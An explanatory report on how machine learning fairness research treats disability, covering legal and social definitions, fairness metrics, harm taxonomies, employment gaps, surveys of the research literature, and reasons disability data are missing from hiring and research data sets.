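# Disability in machine learning fairness: barriers in language technology and automated hiring

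## What do disability and fairness mean here?

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which computer systems learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, websites use them to remove abusive comments, and phones use them to turn speech into text. Research on machine learning fairness examines whether such systems treat some groups worse than others, and how to measure and correct the difference. Most of that work has centered on race and gender, as Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) note in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*. Disability entered the field later and fits its methods less easily, in part because it has no single agreed definition. The definition used determines who counts as disabled, and therefore whose treatment anyone can check.

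### Models and legal definitions

Suppose a Deaf woman applies for a job and receives a link to an automated video interview. (Deaf is commonly capitalized when it refers to people who belong to a signing community.) A recorded voice reads the questions, and the video has no captions. She does badly because she cannot hear the questions.

Scholars of disability would explain her bad result differently depending on which "model" of disability they hold. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) describes the two best known. In the medical model, disability is an impairment, illness or disorder inside a person, which doctors identify by comparison with a standard of the normal body. The problem is then the applicant's hearing, and the remedy is a hearing aid or an implant. In the social model, surroundings and attitudes disable people, so the problem is in the interview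 and can be fixed by adding captions.

Whittaker and colleagues report criticism that the medical and social models are hard to tell apart in practice, and that a strict social model plays down what it is like to live with, for example, chronic pain. Captions would remove nearly all of the Deaf applicant's difficulty with the interview, whereas a flexible interview date would help an applicant with severe migraine but not remove the pain. The choice of model still affects machine learning. A data set that records only diagnoses follows the medical model and doesn't show whether the interview had captions. Wang and colleagues count the uncritical use of the medical model in algorithmic systems as a harm in itself.

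Whittaker and colleagues define ableism as discrimination in favor of non-disabled people or against disabled people. The word also covers norms that treat non-disabled ways of functioning as the standard. An interview designed on the assumption that every applicant can hear is ableist in this wider sense, even if nobody at the company is prejudiced against deaf people.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), the main US law on the subject, defines disability in three parts, set out in the US Code's *Definition of disability* (2020). A person has a disability if they have a physical or mental impairment that "substantially limits one or more major life activities", if they have a record of such an impairment, or if others regard them as having one. The statute lists hearing as a major life activity, so the Deaf applicant qualifies under the first part. Someone who recovered from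 cancer years ago might qualify under the second.

The third part covers, for example, a man with slight hearing loss whom a manager rejects on the suspicion that he is going deaf. According to CTAS, an advisory service for county governments at the University of Tennessee, the law protects him even if the impairment doesn't limit him, unless it is minor and lasts six months or less. But only people with actual disabilities are entitled to reasonable accommodations at work, which are changes to a job or selection process that let a disabled person take part on equal terms. So both applicants can challenge a rejection, but only the Deaf woman is entitled to captions.

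Even the number of disabled people has been a legal issue. The original ADA contained a finding that 43 million Americans had disabilities. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines*, the Supreme Court used that figure to support a narrow reading of the law, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA)*. Congress removed the finding when it amended the Act to restore the broader coverage it had intended.

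Article 1 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities covers people with lasting impairments of the body, mind, intellect or senses that, "in interaction with various barriers", may keep them from taking part in society as equals. According to a United Nations legal note (2023), this list is a minimum, and the treaty's article of definitions does not define disability. The preamble describes disability as an evolving concept. Under the Convention, the applicant's disability arises from the interaction between her deafness and a video without captions, whereas under the first part of the ADA's definition, her status depends on her hearing, whatever the employer does. The Convention's view is close to the social model, though impairment remains part of its description of disability.

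### Who counts, and how many

In its fact sheet *Disability* (2023), the World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, live with a significant disability. The number is growing as people live longer and chronic disease becomes more common.

People with disabilities have very little in common medically. The conditions that the Congressional Research Service lists under the ADA include blindness and deafness (sensory), missing limbs and mobility impairments that require a wheelchair (motor), intellectual disability (cognitive), and schizophrenia and major depression (psychiatric). The list also includes chronic illnesses such as diabetes, epilepsy and multiple sclerosis. Many of these conditions are invisible to a stranger or to a recruiter watching a video. Some disabilities are temporary, such as a broken wrist, though a short-lived injury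 may fall outside a legal definition. Others are episodic. A person with multiple sclerosis may type easily one month and hardly at all the next. A person may also have several disabilities. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, considers this diversity the greatest difference between disability and attributes such as gender or race, because disability can't be reduced to a variable with a handful of values.

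Surveys define disability in different ways. The official US employment survey uses six questions, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists in *People with a Disability* (2026). Interviewers ask whether anyone in the household is deaf or has serious difficulty hearing; is blind or has serious difficulty seeing even with glasses; has serious difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions; has serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs; has difficulty dressing or bathing; or has difficulty running errands alone. One "yes" is enough for a person to count as disabled. By this test, about 13% of Americans aged 16 and over had a disability in 2025, but only about 8% of those aged 16 to 64. In Britain, where the usual criterion is a condition that limits day-to-day activities, almost one in four people of working age identify as disabled, according to a campaigner quoted in Disability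 News Service's *New DWP figures fail again to provide clarity on employment disadvantage* (2026). Much of this roughly threefold difference between the working-age figures probably comes from the questions.

### "Disabled people" or "people with disabilities"

English has two common ways of naming the group. Person-first language ("people with disabilities") puts the person before the condition and is the usual form in American law and UN documents. Identity-first language ("disabled people") treats disability as part of who someone is, as in "Black people" or "gay people." Whittaker and colleagues use the identity-first form, following the scholar and activist Simi Linton, who traced its spread through disability studies and the disability rights movement from the early 1990s. Wang and colleagues also use it, based on a 2022 study by Sharif and colleagues of the terms that disability communities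 prefer.

Communities and individuals differ on whether they prefer "disabled people" or "people with disabilities". This report uses "disabled people" by default because disability scholars and activists have argued for it, and because it fits the social model, on which people are disabled *by* something. It uses "people with disabilities" where a source or a community prefers that term. Disabled activists behind the #SayTheWord campaign on Twitter asked writers to drop euphemisms like "differently abled" and say "disabled".

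### Fairness between groups and between individuals

Disability, like race or sex, is a protected attribute, which means the law forbids discrimination based on it. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for protected attributes, and most belong to one of two families. An example from Trewin illustrates both. A thousand people, 50 of them disabled, apply for a job and take an online test. An automated system then chooses 20 to interview based on their test results, résumés and application letters.

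Group fairness compares statistics between groups. The simplest measure, statistical parity, requires the system to select the same proportion of each group. If 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, compete for 20 interviews, parity requires a 2% selection rate for both groups, which means one disabled applicant and 19 others. A shortlist with no disabled applicants would fail. Other group measures compare error rates, such as how often the system rejects people who would have done the job well. Parity doesn't guarantee that the best-qualified people get interviews, and a system with a good average for all 50 disabled applicants may still exclude the few who are Deaf.

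Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined the idea mathematically in 2012. Their definition uses a metric, a rule that assigns a distance to any two applicants based on how much they differ in what matters for the job. The difference between the two applicants' chances of selection must be no larger than that distance. If two applicants have the same experience and the same test score, the distance between them is zero, so they must have the same chance of selection, whether or not one of them is disabled.

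The outcome then depends on the metric used to judge similarity. Trewin warns about counting the time an applicant takes on the test. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, may need much longer on a badly built test. If the metric includes speed, the blind applicant and an equally knowledgeable sighted one no longer count as similar, and the system can treat them differently without breaking the rule. The Deaf applicant's score on questions she could not hear would distort the comparison in the same way.

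A third idea, fairness through unawareness, is to keep the protected attribute out of the system. It matches ordinary hiring practice, since the ADA bars employers from asking applicants about their disabilities. But it would not have helped the blind applicant, because the system could mark her down for being slow without any data about her blindness.

### Kinds of harm

A system can harm people at points other than selection. Renee Shelby and colleagues published a taxonomy of algorithmic harms in 2023, with five main categories. Wang and colleagues applied it to disability in a review of 76 publications and identified 175 instances of harm. Three of the categories come up often in research on language technology and hiring.

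Allocative harm is the loss of a job, service or other opportunity because of a system's decision, as when the Deaf applicant is rejected for her low interview score. Representational harm is the stereotyping, demeaning or erasing of a group. The review's examples include image generators that often used a wheelchair as the main sign of disability, and a form that did not list depression or anxiety among disabilities, so one person had to state falsely that they had no disability in order to continue. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for one group than for others. Wang and colleagues add a variety of this harm that affects people who cannot check a system's output. For example, a blind person who relies on software to describe a photograph may be unable to tell that the description is wrong. The remaining two categories are interpersonal harms, such as a loss of privacy,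 and societal harms, in which Wang and colleagues include the spread of the medical model.

Quality-of-service harms were especially common in the review. But the review covered literature that included hypothetical scenarios as well as real systems, so its frequencies are a poor guide to how often each harm occurs in practice. The categories also overlap. If the employer added automatic captions and they garbled the questions, the Deaf applicant would suffer a quality-of-service harm that led to an allocative harm.

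### Employment figures

Governments track employment more regularly than any other opportunity. The figures below come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Disability News Service's report on the British government's November 2026 release, and *Labour market statistics for disabled people* (2026) from Whaikaha, New Zealand's Ministry of Disabled People.

| Country and period | Disabled people in work | Non-disabled people in work | Gap (percentage points) | Source |
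|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025, ages 16–64 | 38.1% | 74.8% | 36.7 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| United Kingdom, April–June 2026, working age | 53% | 82.4% | 29.4 | Disability News Service |
| New Zealand, June quarter 2026, ages 15–64 | 36.4% | 78.4% | 42.0 | Whaikaha |

More recently, the Kessler Foundation (2026) reported that 39.8% of disabled people aged 16 to 64 in the United States were employed in August 2026, equal to the record high of November 2025. Figures from different countries are not strictly comparable because they depend heavily on the survey questions.

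Gaps this wide are compatible with a great deal of discrimination but do not prove it, because disabled and non-disabled people differ in other ways that affect employment. The most obvious difference is age. Half of all disabled Americans in the survey are 65 or over, and including them widens the US gap to more than 42 points (22.8% against 65.2%). Disabled Americans are also less likely to have a bachelor's degree (about 24% of those aged 25 and over, against 42% of others). Neither factor accounts for the whole gap, since disabled people are much less likely to have a job in every age group and at every level of education.

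About 75% of disabled Americans are outside the labor force, and only about 3% of those say they want a job. The unemployment rate excludes them because it counts as unemployed only people who are available for work and have recently looked for it. In 2025 the rate was 8.3% for disabled people and 4.1% for everyone else, so a gap remains among people who are working or looking for work. These figures don't show how much of that gap comes from employers' prejudice and how much from other causes, such as a shortage of jobs that people with a given impairment can do.

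The British government's guidance to its statistics, *The employment of disabled people* (2025), warns that disability and employment status affect each other and may change at the same time. Illness may cause someone to leave work, and a long period without work may make someone ill.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret, because the group itself changes. Suppose that 50 out of 100 disabled people have jobs, and that 20 more people, 16 of them already in work, begin to describe themselves as disabled. The employment rate rises from 50% to 55%, even though nobody has been hired. Something like this happened in Britain, where official figures showed the employment gap between disabled and non-disabled people shrinking between 2013 and 2020. Researchers at Cardiff Business School found that the gap rose slightly once they allowed for the growing share of people who reported a limiting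 condition. The government now estimates that this growth accounts for 60% of the change in the number of disabled people in work between 2013 and 2026.

Stronger evidence of discrimination comes from experiments in which researchers vary whether applicants mention a disability and compare employers' responses. In a field experiment by Ameri and colleagues, cited by Trewin, employers gave 26% fewer positive responses to cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in those jobs.

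## How little has fairness research studied disability?

In 2018 Trewin, then in IBM's accessibility research group, wrote that disability discrimination in machine learning "has not been explored in the literature to date", although researchers had already found discrimination by gender, race and age. In the paper's conclusion, Trewin wrote more mildly of "little attention" and cited a 2017 warning by Jutta Treviranus about relying on machine learning alone for systems that must work for everyone. Other researchers have since counted papers, experiments and data sets to measure how much attention disability has received.

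### Mentions in fairness papers

The largest count covers the two main conferences on the ethics of AI, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analyzed 526 papers, nearly everything the two conferences published from 2018 to 2021. They read each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion and noted any group explicitly named as harmed by AI systems.

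According to *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, only 169 papers named a group. Race was mentioned in 102 papers, gender in 89 and disability in 5. Disability was among the ten most-mentioned groups, but it tied for last with the catch-all "marginalised groups". All the other groups were also mentioned far less often than gender. Age came third with 14 papers, and religion had 7.

The figure of five is rough. The annotators did not read the middle of each paper, so they may have missed some discussions of disability. But a single sentence in an introduction was enough for a paper to count, so some of the five may not have studied disability at all.

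Two other reviews drew on different literatures. *Challenges and Solutions in AI for All* (2023) covers 48 papers on diversity and inclusion in AI. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) covers 189 papers on bias from FAccT, the large AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI, and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main body for language technology research.

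| Review | Papers | Gender | Race | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | 526 ethics papers, 2018–2021 | 89 (17%) | 102 (19%) | 5 (1%) |
| *Challenges and Solutions in AI for All* | 48 diversity papers | 23 (48%) | 15 (31%) | 4 (8%) |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 189 bias papers, 2014 to January 2025 | 151 (80%) | 57 (30%) | no figure |

Ghosh and Wilson give no total for disability, though their examples include a study of speech recognition for people who stutter. Their list of the most studied attributes ends with nationality, at 25 papers, so disability probably appeared in fewer. In *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) found 49 sensitive attributes in 139 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2022, most commonly gender, race and age.

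One could object that these counts measure the wrong thing, since most fairness research isn't about any particular group. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports that only around 10% of papers in the field centered on one in 2023, up from 2–6% in 2017–2019. The rest mostly treat fairness in general terms, and a method that equalizes error rates between men and women could in principle do the same for disabled and non-disabled people.

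The same review cites Buyl and colleagues, as well as Binns and Kirkham, who argue for specialized research. An automated interview system, for example, might perform acceptably for disabled people as a group and still fail those with speech impairments. Ghosh and Wilson also warn against assuming that a technique proven on two genders will work when the groups are disabled and non-disabled people. A general method may help disabled people, but researchers can only find out by testing it on data about them.

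### Disability in experiments

Fairness research has rarely studied disability. *No computation without representation* (2020) includes an early, informal tally of experiments in papers from the 2019 FAccT and AIES conferences. Race and gender were the attributes tested in 44 of the 57 experiments. The paper describes the tally as anecdotal.

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) made a much more systematic count in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. They selected 142 fairness papers that tested classification systems on tabular data (data in rows and columns, typically with one row per person). The papers dated from 2014 to June 2021 and came from the fairness conferences, the major machine learning conferences and related workshops. They used 36 data sets between them, and counting each use of a data set in a paper as one experiment gave 280 experiments.

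To decide which attributes the data should contain, they compared six international human rights documents with US lending law and EU employment law. All eight sources prohibit discrimination by race and religion in some form. Five name disability: the Arab, Southeast Asian and EU human rights documents, and the lending and employment laws.

Disability or health variables appeared in 3 of the 36 data sets. Simson and colleagues could identify or reasonably guess which attributes researchers had treated as protected in 233 of the experiments, and none of those experiments included disability or health.

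The zero reflects researchers' reliance on the same data sets rather than 233 separate decisions to ignore disabled people. Two data sets account for 153 of the 280 experiments: Adult, which researchers use to predict people's incomes, and COMPAS, which contains an American court system's risk scores for defendants. Researchers who pick a data set without a disability variable cannot test whether a model treats disabled people fairly. The gap extends beyond disability, since none of the 36 data sets recorded religion. Simson and colleagues attribute only part of the shortage to privacy law.

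Adding more disability variables would help less if researchers handled them the way they handle race. The COMPAS dataset has six racial categories. Among 59 papers that explained how they handled those categories, 38 discarded the smaller groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as it was. Fifty-three papers ended up with two groups. The same treatment would reduce disability to a yes-or-no variable or drop people with uncommon conditions.

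Simson and colleagues also showed that such choices can change the results. Nine papers used a data set about a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, and together they prepared it in seven different ways. For example, some treated age as the protected attribute but divided "young" from "old" at different points. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were fairly similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). The average was 0.04 for one common measure of fairness, so the fairest model on one version could be among the least fair on another. Disability varies by degree, as age does, so a study's conclusions about it could depend as heavily on where the researchers drew the line.

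Simson and colleagues' main collection ended in 2021, so they also checked papers from two 2023 conferences, FAccT and the International Conference on Machine Learning, this time including non-tabular data. The Adult data set was still the most popular. They found "isolated experiments" on disability and none on religion.

### Research in other fields

Disability researchers mostly publish outside the fairness literature. In January 2024, Wang and colleagues searched for papers from 2019 to 2023 that contained the word "disability", a term for AI, and either "harm" or "bias". The search and a few additions from other sources produced 423 publications, and they kept 76. Of the 347 they rejected, 150 mentioned disability only in passing and 160 had no significant analysis of risks or biases. Counting papers by keyword alone would have made the literature look more than five times its real size.

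Nine of the 76 papers came from FAccT and three from AIES. Another 59 came from conferences and journals on accessibility or on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The journal *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* published 16 of these, more than FAccT and AIES together.

This is the best evidence against the claim that researchers have neglected disability, though the proportions partly reflect which venues Wang and colleagues searched. They selected more venues in accessibility and human-computer interaction than in AI ethics, and they did not search the main language technology conferences. The low number for FAccT is harder to attribute to the choice of venues. Chien and colleagues counted 416 papers in its proceedings from 2018 to 2022, so nine papers over a similar period is about 2%.

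Where the research appears also affects what it can show. Many of these papers report disabled people's own accounts of using technology. These accounts can show that a harm happens and what it is like, which error rates can't do. They are much less useful for measuring how often a hiring system rejects disabled applicants. Only 10% of the 175 harms that Wang and colleagues identified were allocative, and they acknowledge that their choice of venues favored harms visible to individual users.

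The review also turned up three patterns of harm that existing taxonomies lacked.

The first is the harm to people who cannot verify a system's output. One paper in the review gives the example that a blind person could hug a stranger whom face recognition software has misidentified as a friend. Developers often try to make errors easier to spot by having a system explain its answers, but the explanation for an image may consist of highlighting the relevant part of the picture, which doesn't help a blind person.

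The second is the rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology. An organization required to provide sign language interpretation might replace its human interpreters with a cheap automatic service that translates badly. It may then meet the minimum legal requirement but leave its Deaf employees worse off. A fairness test of the translation software alone could miss this, because the harm comes partly from the loss of the interpreters.

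Third, AI systems can lend legitimacy to the medical model, for example through software that diagnoses autism or mental illness or flags "abnormal" behavior. Wang and colleagues argue that the medical model makes a social judgment about what is normal look like a fact of nature. They consider this especially serious where people need a diagnosis to receive benefits.

The third pattern is the most open to dispute because it depends on accepting a criticism of the medical model. People sometimes want a diagnosis, and the same review lists delayed autism diagnoses among women as a harm. The total of 175 also depends on judgment, since one researcher did the labeling and the team deliberately did not seek agreement on the labels. Different readers would probably arrive at a different number.

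### Work on language models since 2025

Trewin's stronger statement was out of date within about two years. Whittaker and colleagues published their report on disability and AI in 2019. In 2020, Anhong Guo and colleagues set out a research agenda on AI fairness for people with disabilities, and Hutchinson and colleagues showed that language systems were more likely to label text as toxic if it mentioned disability.

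Most of the recent growth is in work on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. In the second half of 2025, *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) compared ableism in Western and Indian models, *Who's Asking?* (2025) examined bias in answers to questions that mention a disability, and *ABLEIST* (2025) covered hiring scenarios. *AccessEval* (2025) and *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025), which appeared in the same month, tested more broadly how LLMs treat disability. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), on image generators, and *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) followed in February 2026.

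It is unclear whether disability's share of fairness research has grown. *AccessEval* still describes disability bias as "significantly underexplored compared to other demographic biases". Researchers presenting a new benchmark have a reason to emphasize the gap it fills, but none of the counts contradicts them. The most recent count, by Ghosh and Wilson, uses papers collected in January 2025, before any of these seven appeared. Ghosh and Wilson also describe a surge of research on LLM bias in general, so the number of papers on disability could easily have grown without narrowing the gap with gender or race.

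The claim that researchers have ignored disability is no longer accurate for LLMs, and it was already inaccurate for accessibility research. It is much more accurate for experiments that measure fairness in automated decisions, though the latest evidence for this is a 2023 check by Simson and colleagues, now three years old.

The research also covers some disabled people more than others. Blind people and people with low vision featured in 23 of the 76 publications that Wang and colleagues reviewed, more than any other group. Over 80% of the harms tied to a specific disability affected this group, deaf and hard-of-hearing people, people with chronic illnesses, people with mental health disabilities or neurodivergent people. Wang and colleagues found far less about people with motor, learning or cognitive disabilities.

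## Why is disability left out of the data?

Researchers can compare how a system treats disabled and non-disabled people only if someone has recorded who is disabled. They mostly work with data that an employer, a government or an earlier researcher collected. Those data may leave out disability because the collector was forbidden to ask about it or never thought to, or because disabled people chose not to disclose it when asked. A good explanation has to account for why disability is left out when fairness researchers regularly study race and sex, which are also sensitive.

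### Disclosure

Disabled job applicants have good reason to be cautious about disclosure, since employers in the field experiment responded less often to cover letters that mentioned a disability. The research organization Signal49 surveyed 1,000 disabled adults of working age in Canada between December 2024 and January 2025 for its report *Supporting Employees with Disabilities*. About 71% of those with jobs had told their current employer about their disability, but only 57% had told a prospective employer when applying. More than two-thirds worried that disclosure could hurt their chances of being hired. Among people who chose not to disclose, 49% thought the information was unnecessary for doing their job, 47% feared being treated differently, and 30% were concerned about discrimination.

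People also have little control over where the information goes. Trewin cites the case of disabled students who sued ACT, which runs a US college admission test, for revealing their disabilities to the colleges they were applying to.

These surveys probably overstate disclosure, because they include only people willing to tell a pollster about their disability. Telling a manager about a disability also doesn't record it in a database. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, nearly nine in ten respondents had told someone at work about their disability, health condition or neurodivergence. Yet according to Disability:IN's *2025 Disability Index Report* (2025), the median company recorded only 3.5% of its international employees as disabled.

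Personnel records in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) show a lower rate of disability than its staff survey. RDaSH's *Workforce disability equality standard (WDES) annual report 2025* (2025), from an NHS trust in northern England, says personnel records list 9.9% of staff as disabled, while 27.1% reported a long-term condition or illness in the survey. In London the figures for 2022 were 4.4% and 18.1%, according to NHS Providers (2024). Some of the difference comes from the wording of the questions, since many people with a long-term illness don't consider themselves disabled. In a Deloitte survey, over a third of the people who said they could not do some physical or cognitive activity at all did not identify with any of the survey's terms for disability.

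Workers who hide their difficulties also differ from those who don't. The survey in the Institute for Work & Health's *Nearly half of workers with disabilities hide impact of health condition* (2026) covered 695 Canadian workers whose health limited them at work. Of these, 58% had told a supervisor about their limitations, 45% had hidden difficulties from people at work, and about a fifth had done both. Hiding was more common among workers with mental health or cognitive conditions, those on contracts, and those who reported problems with productivity.

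*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) describes this nondisclosure with a function *t*(*x*, *y*, *a*), the probability that a person with characteristics *x*, outcome *y* and protected attribute *a* will report that attribute. If *t* is the same for everyone, say 0.5, missing answers make the sample smaller but don't distort it. If *t* depends on a person's condition or on how well they are doing at work, as the Canadian survey suggests, the people who report a disability no longer represent disabled people as a whole.

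The distortion can go in either direction. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 200 of them disabled, and half of the disabled applicants disclose. The employer selects 160 of the 800 non-disabled applicants (20%) and 20 of the 200 disabled ones (10%), so the true gap is 10 percentage points. An auditor who compares the 100 people who disclosed with everyone else will get a different answer, which depends on which disabled applicants the employer selected:

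| Disabled applicants selected | Selection rate, disclosed | Selection rate, everyone else | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 who disclosed, 10 who did not | 10% | 18.9% | 8.9 |
| 5 who disclosed, 15 who did not | 5% | 19.4% | 14.4 |
| 15 who disclosed, 5 who did not | 15% | 18.3% | 3.3 |

The middle row could arise if recruiters reject people who mention a disability. The last row could arise if an automated test is hardest for people with cognitive conditions and they are also the least likely to disclose. The auditor cannot work out the true gap from the apparent one. Recording the 100 silent applicants as "unknown" instead of "not disabled" would keep them out of the comparison group, but those who disclosed would still be an unrepresentative sample.

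Disclosure is therefore a serious problem for anyone auditing an employer's records. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in research data, which people often provide anonymously. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 796 complete responses to an anonymous survey of people who work in AI. Sixty-one respondents chose "prefer not to say" for disability, about as many as for race (65), though more than for gender (32). These 61 described better workplace experiences than respondents who said they were not disabled, so they were probably not concealing a disability. Some disabled respondents may have answered "no", and the survey circulated mainly through groups for underrepresented people in AI, who may be unusually open. Still, people seem willing to answer a question about disability when their employer isn't asking.

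### Law

Under the ADA, the rules for asking about disability differ from those for asking about race. Before a job offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can perform the job's tasks but not whether the applicant is disabled. After a conditional offer, the employer may ask about disability if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once the person starts work, the question must be job-related and necessary for the business. Hiring software screens applicants almost entirely before the offer, when the restrictions are strictest.

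Until recently, US federal contractors were a large exception to the lack of disability data. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires them to take active steps to employ disabled people. Under a 2013 rule, they had to invite applicants, before any job offer, to identify themselves as disabled, and to repeat the invitation to employees every five years. The form offered three answers: yes, no, and "I do not want to answer". Contractors then compared their workforce with a target of 7% disabled employees.

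The U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) ended both the invitation and the target. The new rule took effect on September 21, 2026, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The Department argues that an invitation is still a question, and that the ADA restricts what employers ask even when answering is optional. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA in employment, has long said in its guidance that the ban does not cover invitations that Section 503 requires. A federal appeals court upheld the 2013 rule in 2014, but it relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since overruled.

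Contractors may still ask about disability if they believe they have a lawful basis. Their legal position is weaker now because the EEOC's guidance refers to invitations required by Section 503, and the Department no longer requires any. Seyfarth advises contractors to stop collecting the data unless they have a separate purpose that complies with the ADA. Many will probably stop, leaving less data for anyone who later wants to audit their hiring software.

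A disabled commenter told the U.S. Department of Labor that disability data were unreliable because many employees with less obvious disabilities did not disclose them.

The ADA's ban explains why disability is missing from most American hiring records, but it can't explain much of the wider gap in research. The contractor rule was in force while fairness research was growing, so many employers had data on disability, though they had little reason to publish it. The ban also doesn't stop university researchers from asking volunteers whether they are disabled, because it applies to employers.

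The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally prohibits organizations from using health data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) points out a conflict with other European law, under which organizations should audit high-risk AI systems for discrimination. An auditor may need to know who is disabled to test for discrimination but be unable to collect that information.

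But the GDPR also restricts data on racial or ethnic origin, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes, so it cannot by itself explain why researchers study race but not disability. It also doesn't explain what the popular Adult and COMPAS data sets contain, since both are American.

Race is easier to measure than disability in one way, because organizations can estimate it without asking. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in preventing discrimination by US lenders. Lenders are often nervous about asking customers for their race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, indicated in a paper that they could instead use a statistical method that infers race from a person's surname and address. Surnames and addresses are not much help in estimating whether someone is disabled.

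### One category or many

If an employer does ask applicants whether they have a disability and records the answer as yes or no, "yes" could mean that an applicant is blind, has diabetes or becomes exhausted after an hour of concentration. The record would not show which applicants had trouble with a timed online test, or what change would have helped them.

More detailed categories solve that problem but produce very small groups. Abdulsalam and colleagues had 92 respondents with a disability or chronic condition. To protect anonymity, they did not report results for any group smaller than 30, so they gave no separate results for the 25 trans respondents. If they had divided the 92 equally among four types of disability, each group would have had 23 people, too few to report.

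The concern is re-identification, or working out who someone is from data that don't include their name. If a company has one office in a small town and its records include a 34-year-old woman there with muscular dystrophy, her colleagues will know who she is. The U.S. Department of Labor made a similar argument when it rejected anonymous collection as a compromise, saying that anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small pool of applicants. Some data are distinctive in themselves, such as a recording of someone with an unusual speech impairment.

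*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reports that publishers of health data routinely leave out HIV status and substance abuse to prevent re-identification. This protects patients, but nobody can then use the data to check whether a medical system works as well for people with HIV as for other patients.

Simson and colleagues consider it plausible that researchers have put other attributes first because they worry about oversimplifying something as varied as disability. That worry has probably deterred some researchers, but fairness researchers haven't been so careful with race, which they often reduce to two groups. The variety of disability better explains the shortage of detailed data than the absence of even a crude yes-or-no variable.

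### Data collection

The way researchers collect and clean data can also exclude disabled people. If a blind person's screen reader can't read an online form, the researchers may get no answers from that person, or may record a misleadingly long completion time. Trewin warns that machine learning often treats outliers, data points far from the rest, as "noise" to be disregarded. A researcher who deletes the slowest 1% of responses as errors may be deleting most of the responses from screen reader users. Trewin bases this argument on how the methods work and does not estimate how many disabled people are lost this way.

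Keeping unusual records in the data may not be enough. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which Jutta Treviranus found that models for self-driving vehicles would run over a person who moved backward in a wheelchair. After examples of wheelchair users were added to the training data, the models still failed, and with more confidence. Treviranus suspected that people moving backward were still outliers among the new examples.

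Some data from disabled people do exist. Kamikubo and colleagues examined 190 data sets from 1984 to 2021 with contributions from disabled people and older adults, including recordings of people with speech impairments, videos of Deaf signers and photographs taken by blind people. About 84 were available for direct download and another 41 on request. Such data can help researchers test whether speech or image recognition works for disabled people, but they are of little use for testing a system that ranks job applicants or approves loans.

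They also have gaps of their own:

| Information about contributors | Share of the 190 data sets |
|---|---|
| Gender | 54.2% |
| Age | 46.8% |
| Education | 12.1% |
| Race or ethnicity | 4.7% |
| None of these | 37.4% |

Only nine data sets gave race or ethnicity, eight of them from US institutions. Researchers could therefore use most of the data sets to test whether a system works for people who stutter, for example, but not whether it works equally well for Black and white people who stutter. In the data sets that gave gender, men and boys made up 60% of contributors on average. The imbalance was greatest for developmental disabilities (28% women and girls) and autism (33%), and absent for blind people and people with low vision. The imbalance for autism partly reflects who gets a diagnosis, since doctors diagnose about four times as many males as females.

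Privacy may account for some of the missing information. About 69% of the data sets unavailable to outsiders included at least some demographic details, compared with 57% of those open to the public. But the people who published data often took few precautions to protect privacy. Of the 89 data sets with information on age, 36% listed each person's age and only seven used age ranges, a simple way to make contributors harder to identify.

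### Habit

When many researchers use the same few data sets, the original collectors' choices persist. Tomasev and colleagues describe how this happens with sexual orientation. The original collector doesn't think to ask about it, so later researchers inherit a data set without that information. Researchers also want to compare new methods with older ones, which is easiest on the same data. They therefore keep using Adult and COMPAS because earlier studies did, and this keeps the focus on race and sex.

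The law bars lenders from discriminating on several characteristics, but an engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders mostly tested their credit models for race and sex. The engineer said they were "not very interested" in working out how to test for the rest because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing". A lawyer added that testing without a legal mandate could expose a firm to more legal risk. One engineer's account isn't enough to establish how common this attitude is, but it suggests that what regulators accept matters as much as what the law says.

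The strongest evidence that researchers omit disability out of habit is that, in the experiments Simson and colleagues could classify, they ignored it even in the three data sets that recorded disability or health. Privacy law may have kept the variable out of other data sets, but it can't explain why researchers didn't use it in these. But three data sets are not many, and the evidence would be weaker if researchers seldom used them at all.

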